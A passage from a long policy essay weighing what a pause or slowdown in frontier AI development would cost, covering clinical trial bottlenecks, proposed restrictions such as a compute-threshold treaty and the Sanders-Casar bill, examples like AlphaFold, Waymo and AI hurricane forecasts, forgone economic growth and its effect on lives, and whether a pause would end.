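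Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily good. The researchers therefore also counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often the dangerous ones. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that AI missed many more of these cancers. Researchers would need years of further follow-up to find out whether fewer women died.

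The evidence on AI advice to doctors is more mixed. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Kenya, where some clinicians had an assistant built on an OpenAI model. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and judged that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. There was no clear difference between the two groups in whether patients reported feeling better.

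In a smaller American experiment, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4, then a leading model. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The model's ability clearly wasn't what limited the doctors who had it, because they used so little of it. Current models are much stronger, but doctors also have to learn when to trust them.

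A pause in training new models may do little for some time to delay the benefits of tools like these. Most hospitals have yet to adopt the tools that already exist, and a pause wouldn't stop them from doing so.

### Could AI make the trials faster too?

The case so far for a low pass-through assumes that trials stay as slow as they are now, but Amodei thinks they needn't. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that without reform AI will "jam or overload" a system built on the assumption that most drugs don't work. He asks regulators to start setting standards now for the evidence they would accept from AI, so that companies can stop running unnecessary tests as soon as the new methods work.

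He suggests several steps that AI might shorten or replace. Models could predict how a drug moves through the body, which doses are worth trying and whether the drug is toxic, so that companies need fewer tests on animals. Researchers could build a synthetic control arm, in which data from other patients or a simulation replace part of the placebo group. They could also make more use of surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about, such as tumour shrinkage instead of survival.

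Some of the speed-up wouldn't need new rules, since trials of better drugs can be smaller. For a simple trial with two groups and the usual statistical standards, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = 16 / *e*²

Here *e* is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much that outcome varies between patients. Each group needs 400 people if *e* is 0.2, but only 100 if *e* is 0.4. Doubling the effect cuts the number of patients by three quarters, which makes recruitment much quicker and frees patients for trials of other drugs.

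But a smaller trial still has to last long enough for signs of the disease to appear, and it is less likely to detect rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Surrogate endpoints could save the most time in slow diseases such as Alzheimer's, where a trial that waits for the final outcome may take many years. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial already uses a surrogate, measuring lung capacity instead of deaths. But surrogates can mislead badly. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In a large trial that Echt and colleagues reported in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on one of two such drugs died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. AI might find better surrogates in old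 patient records, but records of old drugs may not reveal how a new kind of drug can go wrong.

Trials can also go faster without AI. Pfizer and BioNTech first gave people their COVID-19 vaccine in spring 2020, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use that December. The companies overlapped the phases of testing and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. COVID-19 was also so common that a trial of more than 43,000 people produced a result within months. Nobody could test an Alzheimer's drug that quickly, but regulators and companies could overlap phases and shorten the waits between them for many other drugs.

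Such reform could make up for the time lost to a slowdown in AI, and it would also help patients who need drugs invented without AI.

But governments could reform trials without slowing AI, which would help patients even more. Reform can also increase the number of deaths caused by a delay in AI. In the example of the disease that kills 600,000 people a year, suppose governments add enough trial capacity to remove the 9.6-month queue. If AI arrives on time, patients get the drug 9.6 months sooner, and 480,000 more people live. If AI arrives a year late, the extra capacity saves nobody, because the queue would have cleared before the drug existed anyway. A 12-month delay therefore leads to 600,000 more deaths with the reform, compared with 120,000 without it.

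## Whether the benefits need the most advanced general models

A slowdown delays a cure only if it delays the AI that would have led to the cure. The benefits could come from three sources:

- **Existing general models**, which many more people and organisations could use, and use better.
- **Specialised systems** that do one job, such as predicting protein shapes, forecasting the weather or driving a car.
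- **Future general models**, more capable than any that exist now.

A pause on frontier AI directly delays only future general models. Hospitals can still adopt models that are already on sale, and engineers can still improve driving software. Some proposed laws would restrict much more than such a pause would.

### What different restrictions would stop

The most detailed plan for a long halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would monitor any training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would make exceptions for safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars.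 Scher and colleagues admit that the world would forgo some beneficial AI, possibly for decades.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2, the version that made Hassabis's protein work famous, took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, so its developers wouldn't have needed approval. But ESM3, a 2024 model that designs new proteins, took slightly more than 10²⁴, so a limit meant for general models would have applied to it unless officials granted an exception.

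The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 is much broader. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and it would ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, a much lower bar than usual. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) adds that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors said today's models have. Reason is a libertarian magazine with little sympathy for such laws, but its reading seems right. A hospital that relied on one of those models would have to stop using it.

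In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) says a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent ban.

A slowdown could also give people more access to existing models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move computing power away from making models more capable. To illustrate, they describe a company that cuts the share of its computing power spent on that work from 64% to 19% and raises the share spent on serving customers from 19% to 51%, which gives customers about 2.7 times as much. The extra computing power would help only if customers had a use for it. They roughly estimate that capping the share spent on making models more capable at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI rapidly improves itself.

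| Measure | Existing general models | Specialised systems | Future general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier pause | Use continues | Work continues | Delayed |
| Larsen and Dean's reallocation | Use could grow | Work continues | Delayed |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Use continues | Work mostly continues, with exceptions for the largest | Stopped, possibly for decades |
| Sanders-Casar bill, as Reason reads it | Strongest models illegal | Legal unless they have a listed trait | Paused or banned |

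### Tools instead of general intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people can have most of what they want from AI without AGI. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would keep building "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. For example, AlphaFold is extremely good at one task but takes no actions of its own, and a driverless car acts by itself but can only drive.

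Aguirre thinks we "may lose surprisingly little" by holding off on AGI, because biologists and chemists with powerful tools could speed up medicine themselves. He accepts that cures for all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But humanity can still build AGI later if it proves necessary, whereas it can't undo a catastrophe. This asymmetry holds for humanity as a whole, but it doesn't help people who die waiting for a cure.

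The boundary he proposed in 2025 has also become harder to draw. Companies now sell general models that work on long tasks with little supervision, so some of what he wanted to keep out is already in use.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term covers unrelated technologies, from protein prediction to chatbots, and that grouping them together is part of the marketing. If she is right, AlphaFold's success is a poor reason to build a larger chatbot. One can accept this point without sharing her scepticism of the whole field.

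Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, would distinguish between capabilities rather than types of model. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, he wrote that the world needs tools to pace "the riskiest capabilities" if it is to enjoy benefits such as cures for diseases. Pacing only those capabilities is harder when the same capability is both useful and dangerous, as is often the case. The knowledge of viruses needed to design a vaccine could also help someone make a virus more dangerous, and a model that can improve a protein predictor can probably improve other AI too.

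Supporters of pacing also haven't agreed on what to restrict. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. He expects its supporters to claim benefits it wouldn't deliver, and its opponents to attack plans nobody has made.

### Abilities that people haven't used yet

If organisations use only a small part of what current models can do, they could keep improving for years without a new model. The technology analyst Ben Thompson calls this kind of gap an overhang. In *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), he argues that models have improved so fast that they have created several overhangs, and that slower progress would shrink them. He still rejects the case for pacing AI progress, and suspects that it happens to suit the leading AI companies.

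Thompson also gives an example of a large gain that didn't require a new model. Earlier in 2026, he had argued that changes to the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task, made Anthropic's Opus 4.5 dramatically more useful. Engineers could keep making such improvements during a pause on training.

Microsoft likewise describes the gap between what models can do and what companies deploy as enormous. Microsoft has a commercial interest in selling more AI, but economists have seen the same gap with earlier technologies. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford describes a "J-curve", in which productivity dips while firms reorganise and rises only later.

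Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make this a general claim. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. They think anyone who identifies a bottleneck should try to widen it, for example by asking why regulators can't accept more drug tests done by computer simulation. They don't conclude that AI should slow down.

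Slow adoption, like slow trials, reduces the harm from a delay only if there is a backlog to work through. Hospitals with a backlog of useful older tools could spend a two-year pause installing them. But a newer model might clear the backlog faster because it requires less staff training and supervision.

Current models' unused abilities in one field don't make up for missing abilities in another. A law firm may have ten years of improvements to make with current models, but that doesn't help an Alzheimer's patient if no current model can help find a cure.

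### What general models add

Mathematics provides the best evidence that general models can do more than specialised ones. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached the silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. But people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard, working from the problems in ordinary English and within the students' time limit.

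AI has since moved from contests to research. In 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a specialised system, found faster ways to multiply certain small matrices, which are grids of numbers. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the work needed to multiply very large matrices grows as the size of the matrix to the power 9/4, even with the best possible method (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Many researchers had expected the power to be 2. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space.

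These results make it much harder to argue that AI can only rearrange what people already know. But mathematics is unusually suited to AI, because a model can try thousands of approaches and a computer can quickly check whether each one produces a valid formal proof. In biology the answer often depends on an experiment that takes months. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks. In their own test, AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

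Biologists also lack much of the information they need. A mathematical problem contains, at least in principle, everything needed to solve it, but reasoning alone cannot reveal what a drug does to an ageing liver if nobody has measured it.

General models have still produced good ideas in biology. In early 2025 Google gave its AI co-scientist, built on the general model Gemini, a question about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days its top hypothesis matched a finding that José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years establishing but had not yet published. The achievement was smaller than it first appeared, because the group had published part of the answer in 2023. But no one can read all of the biology literature, and a model that connects scattered findings could save researchers years. General models seem likely to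 help biologists choose better experiments long before they make experiments unnecessary.

General models also help specialised ones. AlphaFold 2 uses attention, a method for working out which parts of the input matter to each other, and draws on 2017 work by Google researchers on machine translation. Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, has built an experimental driving model on Gemini. A pause on large training runs would leave engineers with fewer new ideas to borrow, though they could still use published ones. Scher and colleagues' treaty would limit new ideas further, because it also restricts research into better algorithms.

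Sales of frontier models also help pay for the chips, data centres and researchers that specialised projects share, and investors may put in less if they expect no better models. But DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 before chatbots earned anything, and Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion to design drugs. If every company paused, they would keep earning money from their existing models, with no newer rivals to undercut them. A company that paused alone would face a greater risk to its funding.

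### Four examples

Consider the same measure in each case: a two-year pause on training frontier general models, with specialised work and existing models left alone.

A pause on the most advanced general models from 2018 to 2020 would have delayed GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models, but AlphaFold 2 would probably still have arrived in 2020. It was trained on about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had collected over almost half a century. A ban on research into new kinds of neural network could have delayed it by slowing work on attention, a technique it used.

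Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. These systems learn from decades of weather records and don't depend on general models, so pausing work on the most advanced general models from 2023 to 2025 would have delayed them very little. A ban on all AI training could have deprived people of a day's warning before a storm.

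**Driverless cars.** Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. An independent study of about 50 million miles, described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

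Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. They also haven't driven far enough to show much about deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about three over the distance the cars have driven.

A pause on general models from 2023 to 2025 would have kept almost none of these cars off the road. It might have delayed the experimental models built on Gemini, and perhaps the future systems Waymo uses to handle unfamiliar roads.

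A ban that took the cars off the road would be different. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that at 4 million miles a week it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, two years without the service would mean about 90 more such crashes. That may be too high. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. Waymo's cars had 8 serious crashes for every 100 that people would have had over the same distance, so they prevented 92. If people would have driven only half the distance, they would have had 50, and the cars prevented 42. The two-year total would then fall to about 40. The true number is probably in between, since taxi drivers also cover many miles without a passenger.

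Waymo could save far more people if it grew. It drives 4 million miles a week, roughly one in 15,000 of the miles Americans drive. To grow, it needs more cars, maps and permits, none of which depends on a new frontier model.

The case for general models is strongest for a cure for ageing. AlphaFold, a specialised system, had plenty of data and a clear target, because researchers could compare each predicted protein shape with the real one. Researchers who study ageing don't agree on what to measure, and they would have to follow people for decades to see whether a treatment lengthened their lives. A specialised system can't learn to solve a problem that nobody has defined, but a far more capable general model might work out what to measure and which experiments to run. The same may be true of Alzheimer's disease.

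If a cure depends on the most advanced general models, a two-year pause could delay it by two years. If the main obstacle is slow experiments in living people, the pause might delay it by only a few months. Suppose, for illustration, that the two cases are equally likely, that the delay is two years in the first and zero in the second, and that the cure would prevent 100,000 deaths a day. The expected delay is then one year, and the expected loss is 36.5 million lives.

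That figure is hundreds of thousands of times the number of serious crashes in the driverless-car example. An estimate that a frontier pause would cause a very large number of deaths therefore depends almost entirely on cures that nobody yet knows how to find. Those cures may be possible, and finding them may well require more advanced AI. But AlphaFold, storm forecasts and robotaxis can't support the estimate, because a frontier pause would have barely affected any of them.

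### Going slower to arrive sooner

Some people who want AI's benefits quickly think that slowing frontier development could deliver them sooner. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) is subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A serious accident could turn the public against AI and lead governments to ban useful systems along with dangerous ones.

Gene therapy is one precedent. In 1999 an 18-year-old American, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial. Regulators tightened their oversight, many investors lost interest, and the US didn't approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. Technical problems also caused much of that delay.

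Driverless cars are a more recent case. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian about six metres in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service the following year. Waymo had expanded more cautiously, and Hubbard reports that it gave more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. The accident ruined Cruise, but Waymo's service continued, which is good evidence that caution can benefit a company and weaker evidence that one accident would hold back the whole industry.

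If a backlash would freeze AI for 20 years, a two-year pause would bring the benefits sooner on average if it made the freeze more than 10 percentage points less likely, since 10% of 20 years is two years. If the freeze would last five years, the pause would have to cut its probability by more than 40 points, which is a very large reduction.

The pause could also fail to prevent the backlash, or make a permanent ban easier to pass by getting people used to the idea. Nobody has good estimates of either probability. But the backlash has already reached Congress. Reason reports that Casar now wants a shorter bill, aimed only at AI that builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might vote for it.

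## Forgone economic growth

People hope AI will bring cures, but they also expect it to make everyone richer. Because growth compounds, small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in wealth over a few decades. A short pause would delay the growth from AI without necessarily lowering its rate, so compounding doesn't imply that a pause would leave the world far poorer forever.

### A late start or a slower climb

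Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and grows by 2% annually, and AI would raise the growth rate to 10%. The table shows the economy's output if AI arrives now, in a year, or never.

| Years from now | AI on time | AI one year late | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 102 | 102 |
| 10 | 259 | 241 | 122 |
| 20 | 673 | 624 | 149 |

If AI arrives a year late, output is 7.3% lower after one year and still 7.3% lower after twenty, because the economies with and without the delay grow at the same rate after the first year. The gap widens from 8 units to 49, but the delayed economy reaches each level of output about nine and a half months later, rather than a full year, because it grew by 2% during the delay.

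Without AI, the economy falls further behind every year. After ten years it is less than half as large as it would have been with it, and after twenty it is less than a quarter as large.

Policies short of a ban can also cause this second kind of loss. Suppose permanent rules let AI arrive on time but held growth to 9% instead of 10%. For the first eight years, the rules would reduce output by less than the one-year delay would. After thirty years, output would be 24% lower than without the rules, and the gap would still be growing.

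If the economy grows at rate *g* without AI and AI adds *a*, then:

share of later output lost to a one-year delay = *a* / (1 + *g* + *a*)

This is slightly less than *a*. A year's delay therefore costs about 1 per cent of output for each percentage point that AI adds to yearly growth. The formula assumes a pass-through of 1, so the bottlenecks that slow medicine would also lower this result.

In its summary of a large survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* puts US output in 2050 at $43.7 trillion if growth is 2.5% a year and $54.7 trillion if it is 3.5%. The $11 trillion difference is the cost of missing the faster growth for the whole period, though someone who opposes a pause could mistakenly quote it as the cost of the pause. Missing the faster growth for one year would cost about 1% of output in 2050, or half a trillion dollars.

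### How much growth is at stake

Economists disagree about *a* by a factor of several hundred.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, gives an estimate near the bottom of the range. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) reports that he expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. His estimate, made in 2024, is low because he thought most of the tasks AI could affect were worth little, were ones AI couldn't yet do reliably, or both. AI has become much more reliable since then, so the second reason is now weaker.

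The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to make the US economy 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075. It expects AI to add most to yearly growth in the early years, with growth returning almost to its old rate once firms have automated the work that AI can do. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. The size of the gain depends on how quickly firms adopt AI and on how much of the economy it improves. If AI makes legal advice cheap but not nursing, people spend a growing share of their income on nursing, and slow productivity growth in nursing holds back growth in the whole economy.

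Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public how fast the US economy would grow. The median answer in every group was 2.5% a year, compared with 2% in typical official and private forecasts for the medium term. Even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical work by 2030, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5%. The economists pointed out that power plants and robot factories take years to build, that populations are ageing, and that electricity took decades to raise productivity. But they were very unsure, and their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

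When the survey closed in February 2026, the economists gave such rapid progress a 14% chance. They might think it more likely now. But Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive, so faster progress won't resolve the disagreement by itself.

The highest growth forecasts come from models in which AI replaces workers in more and more tasks. Labour is the slowest-growing input, so it stops limiting growth once AI can do most jobs. *GATE* (2025), a model built by Epoch AI, combines a forecast of AI based on computing power with a model of automation and a model of growth. In the documentation, Epoch AI describes the model's central feedback loop, in which investment buys the computing power to train and run better AI, AI automates more work, and the extra output pays for more investment.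 In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the model produces surges in growth more easily than expected. They place the model between Acemoglu's view and that of researchers who find growth above 30% a year plausible.

The next table shows what a one-year delay would cost under each forecast. It assumes a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's, that would otherwise grow by 2%.

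| Forecast | What drives it | Growth AI adds, in points a year | Output lost to a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI does few valuable tasks reliably | 0.07 | 0.07%, or $21 billion |
| Penn Wharton, to 2035 | Gains fade once firms have adopted AI | 0.15 | 0.15%, or $44 billion |
| OECD | Adoption is quick, but some sectors gain little | 0.4 to 1.3 | 0.4% to 1.3%, or $120 billion to $380 billion |
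| Economists surveyed, rapid AI progress | AI surpasses people, but the economy adapts slowly | 1.5 | 1.4%, or $430 billion |
| Explosive growth of 30% | AI replaces labour and pays for its own expansion | 28 | 22%, or $6.5 trillion |

That is about $60 a year for each American under Acemoglu's forecast and $19,000 under explosive growth. For the lowest forecasts, even the small figures are too high in the long run. If AI's boost lasts ten years and then stops, an economy that starts a year late reaches the same level a year later, and the gap closes.

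The size of the benefit is also connected to the size of the danger. Growth of 30% requires AI that can replace people in nearly every job, including building better AI, and that is the kind of AI people want to slow. To be consistent, anyone who assumes explosive growth when estimating the losses from delay must also assume AI this capable when assessing the risks.

### Pricing a slowdown in lost services

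Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what an AI company's customers would give up, rather than forecasting growth. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a company moving from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months. The company doubles its computing power every six months and uses 45% of it to serve customers, 50% to develop stronger models and 5% for safety research. Stronger models increase the monthly risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the risk from every later model.

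In the model, a regulator promises to keep the combined risk from three leading companies below about 5% in any month, and to delay no milestone by more than 12 months, so that a foreign rival can't take the lead. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how much a month of safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Without any safety knowledge, running the final AI model would carry 57 times the permitted risk, so the company has to halve the risk almost six times. If it devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes 17.2, which is within the 30 months available (the original 18 plus the 12 of delay). If safety research were half as productive as Gan's central value, the job would take over 34 months, and no rule could keep both promises.

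In Gan's solution, the company stops developing stronger models and spends up to a year on safety alone. By then it has four times the computing power, so it can repeat its original development schedule with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, which leaves plenty for more safety research.

How much customers lose depends on the lowest productivity of safety research that the regulator must allow for. Gan's central value, which he calls the fitted productivity, comes from the AI Futures Project's view that a system of strict safety reviews would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. To guarantee both promises even if safety research is 31% less productive than that, the company needs the full year and all its spare computing power. Customers then get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of services, and the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared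 with 75% at full speed. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the fitted value, 7.5 months of safety work are enough. Customers then lose 4.1%, and the probability of catastrophe is again 8%.

The losses look small partly because services grow so fast that most of the five-year total comes in the last years. Over the first two years, customers lose all of the benefit under the stricter guarantee and about half under the less strict one, which matters to anyone who needs a diagnosis then.

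Gan describes the numbers as "judgments, not estimates." He notes that AI researchers in surveys typically put the risk at 5% to 10%, far below 75%. He totals lost services and catastrophe risk separately, but a rough calculation can combine them by assuming that a catastrophe ends all services. If the risk at full speed is 75%, customers can expect less than a third of the five years' services at full speed and about 88% under the cheaper guarantee. If the risk at full speed is only 5% and the safety work reduces it in proportion, customers can expect about 95% either way. On these assumptions, the cheaper guarantee can be expected to save at least as many services as it loses, even at the low end of the surveys and without counting the deaths.

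But all this depends on safety research working. If it produced no protection, limiting the computing power for stronger models would raise the risk by 5.4 points, because the company would spend longer running dangerous ones. The model also assumes that computing power keeps doubling whatever the company does, though a company that sells nothing for 30 months would struggle to pay for that growth.

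### From income to lives

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared life expectancy and income across countries. A little more income went with much longer lives in the poorest countries but made hardly any difference in the richest. Preston also found that people in the 1960s lived much longer than people with the same income had in the 1930s. He concluded that rising income explained only 10% to 25% of the world's gain in life expectancy over that time. Most of the rest came from better medicine and public health, which reached countries that were still poor.

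Higher incomes save lives. Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers estimated in 1996 that when a country's income is 10% higher, its infant and child mortality is eventually 2% to 4% lower. They tried to isolate the effect of income by using changes in growth that children's health was unlikely to have caused. More direct evidence comes from Kenya, where a charity gave poor rural households about $1,000 each. Walker, Miguel and colleagues reported in 2025 that infant deaths in these households fell by almost half. The effect was strongest near clinics with doctors, where households could spend the money on care.

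Almost five million children under five die every year. Suppose AI would raise annual growth in poor countries from 2% to 10%, but it comes a year late. Incomes would then be 7.3% lower than if it had come on time. On Pritchett and Summers' estimate, that would mean about 70,000 to 150,000 more child deaths a year, though the number would shrink as child mortality fell. If AI added only Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to annual growth, the delay would mean about 700 to 1,300 more child deaths a year.

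In rich countries the link is weak, and deaths can even fall when output does. Finkelstein and colleagues found that American death rates fell during the recession that began in 2007, and fell most in the areas that lost the most jobs, partly because the air became cleaner. A recession is very different from decades of slower growth, which would also mean less money for hospitals and research. But it would be a mistake to convert a trillion dollars of lost American output into deaths at the Kenyan rate.

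### Who would get the money

The estimate of 70,000 to 150,000 deaths assumes that poor countries would share fully in the boom, but they may not. The World Bank (2026) warns that developing economies that can't adopt AI widely risk falling further behind, and many people in poor countries lack reliable electricity, let alone a computer. These countries need the growth, as the World Bank expects the rate at which the world economy can grow without causing inflation to average about 2.2% this decade, down from 3.6% in the 2000s. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that AI could also make it harder for developing countries to grow rich in the ways that others did in the 20th century. Bangladesh would lose its garment industry, which lifted many of its people out of poverty, if a robot in Ohio could sew a shirt for less than a worker in Dhaka.

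Within rich countries, the gains could go mostly to the already wealthy. In the survey's scenario of rapid progress, the median respondent expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 75% of the nation's wealth by 2030 and 80% by 2050. Economists also expected AI to remove about 10 million jobs by 2050. Karger and colleagues cite work by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains. In that scenario, a year's delay would give a worker whom AI would have replaced an extra year of wages.

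So the total output lost is a poor measure of the harm. Extra income is worth less to people who already have plenty, an idea central to the economist Charles Jones's models of AI risk. It saves the most lives among the poor, who may be the last to receive it. The world's poorest people would lose a great deal from delay if AI would otherwise bring Amodei's "dream scenario" of 20% growth in developing economies, but little if the growth would have stayed in America.

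### Growth has to stop somewhere

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected to treating growth as decisive, arguing that material progress must level off long before human history ends. If the economy grew 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would become about 10⁸⁶ times larger. The Milky Way contains only about 10⁶⁸ atoms, so each atom would have to produce vastly more than the whole world does today.

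If there is a plateau, the loss from a delay is limited. Christiano imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People living in the 19th century would be much better off, but after that the same things would happen, only a hundred years sooner. Likewise, if AI comes a year late, humanity reaches the plateau up to a year later, and loses at most the difference between one year on the plateau and one year at today's standard of living. That could be huge by today's standards, but it is a tiny fraction of a future that lasts thousands of years. In a catastrophe, humanity could lose all of that future. Christiano therefore thinks the overall speed of progress matters much less than which technologies come first and whether people learn to solve problems faster than they create them.

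People alive today, however, won't be around for most of that plateau. A mother in Malawi whose child dies during the delay doesn't get the child back when the world catches up. Christiano accepts this. He calls faster AI progress a huge boon for the present generation, and says that slower growth leaves people now alive worse off, and their children and grandchildren even more so. He finds the disagreement painful for that reason. His argument works if future people count about as much as present ones. It is still true for someone who cares mainly about the next fifty years, but mostly irrelevant to their concerns.

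Christiano's argument also applies only to delays that end. If humanity never builds advanced AI and never reaches the same plateau another way, it loses the difference in every later year.

### Would a pause end?

A pause could turn into a long halt without anyone planning it. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that steady improvement in computer chips and a huge increase in investment drive AI. The investment depends on momentum, the cost of debt and market sentiment. If a pause broke the momentum, investors would be hard to win back, and only the slow improvement in chips would still drive AI. The pause would then probably become an "AI winter", a long period with little money for AI.

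Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, thinks there is little risk that AI development, once paused, would not restart for an extremely long time (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

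Some technologies have recovered quickly from a slowdown, but not all. In 1974 biologists agreed to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different species. They resumed within about two years under safety rules, and by 1982 patients could get human insulin made with the technique. Nuclear power stalled for much longer. US regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, though rising costs had put utilities off even before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. AI itself has recovered from two winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Investors left then because AI did little that people would pay for. Companies already earn billions from today's models, and they could keep selling them during a pause on training.

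That makes a permanent collapse unlikely, but wolajacy's fear matters even without one. In the earlier example, where AI would lift economic growth from 2% to 10%, a one-year delay lowers later output by 7.3% and a ten-year delay lowers it by 53%. If a one-year pause has a 10% chance of lasting ten years, the expected loss rises to almost 12%, which is more than half again the loss from a pause certain to end after one year.

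Some people also want the halt to be long. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a family of plans for a global pause that would ideally last decades, during which supporters might "fortify" it so that it could continue indefinitely. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) instead defends a pause by a single company, which would resume training if its rivals didn't follow. During the pause, its staff would work on safety and on products, so the company would still have something to sell. Such a pause would give investors much less reason to flee, but it would also gain very little time for safety if the rivals kept going.

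## Dangers that continue while AI is delayed

Nuclear weapons, new viruses and asteroids remain just as dangerous while AI is delayed. If advanced AI could protect people from them, a delay would leave people exposed for longer, as well as postponing cures and higher incomes. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates about AI risk, records five speakers who argue that superintelligent AI could solve threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change.

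Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. Nuclear war is a state risk because each year that countries keep warheads ready to launch brings another chance of war. A step risk comes once, from making a transition such as launching the first superintelligence. Waiting a year adds a year of state risk, and it lowers the step risk only if someone uses the year to make the launch safer.

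### When to stop waiting

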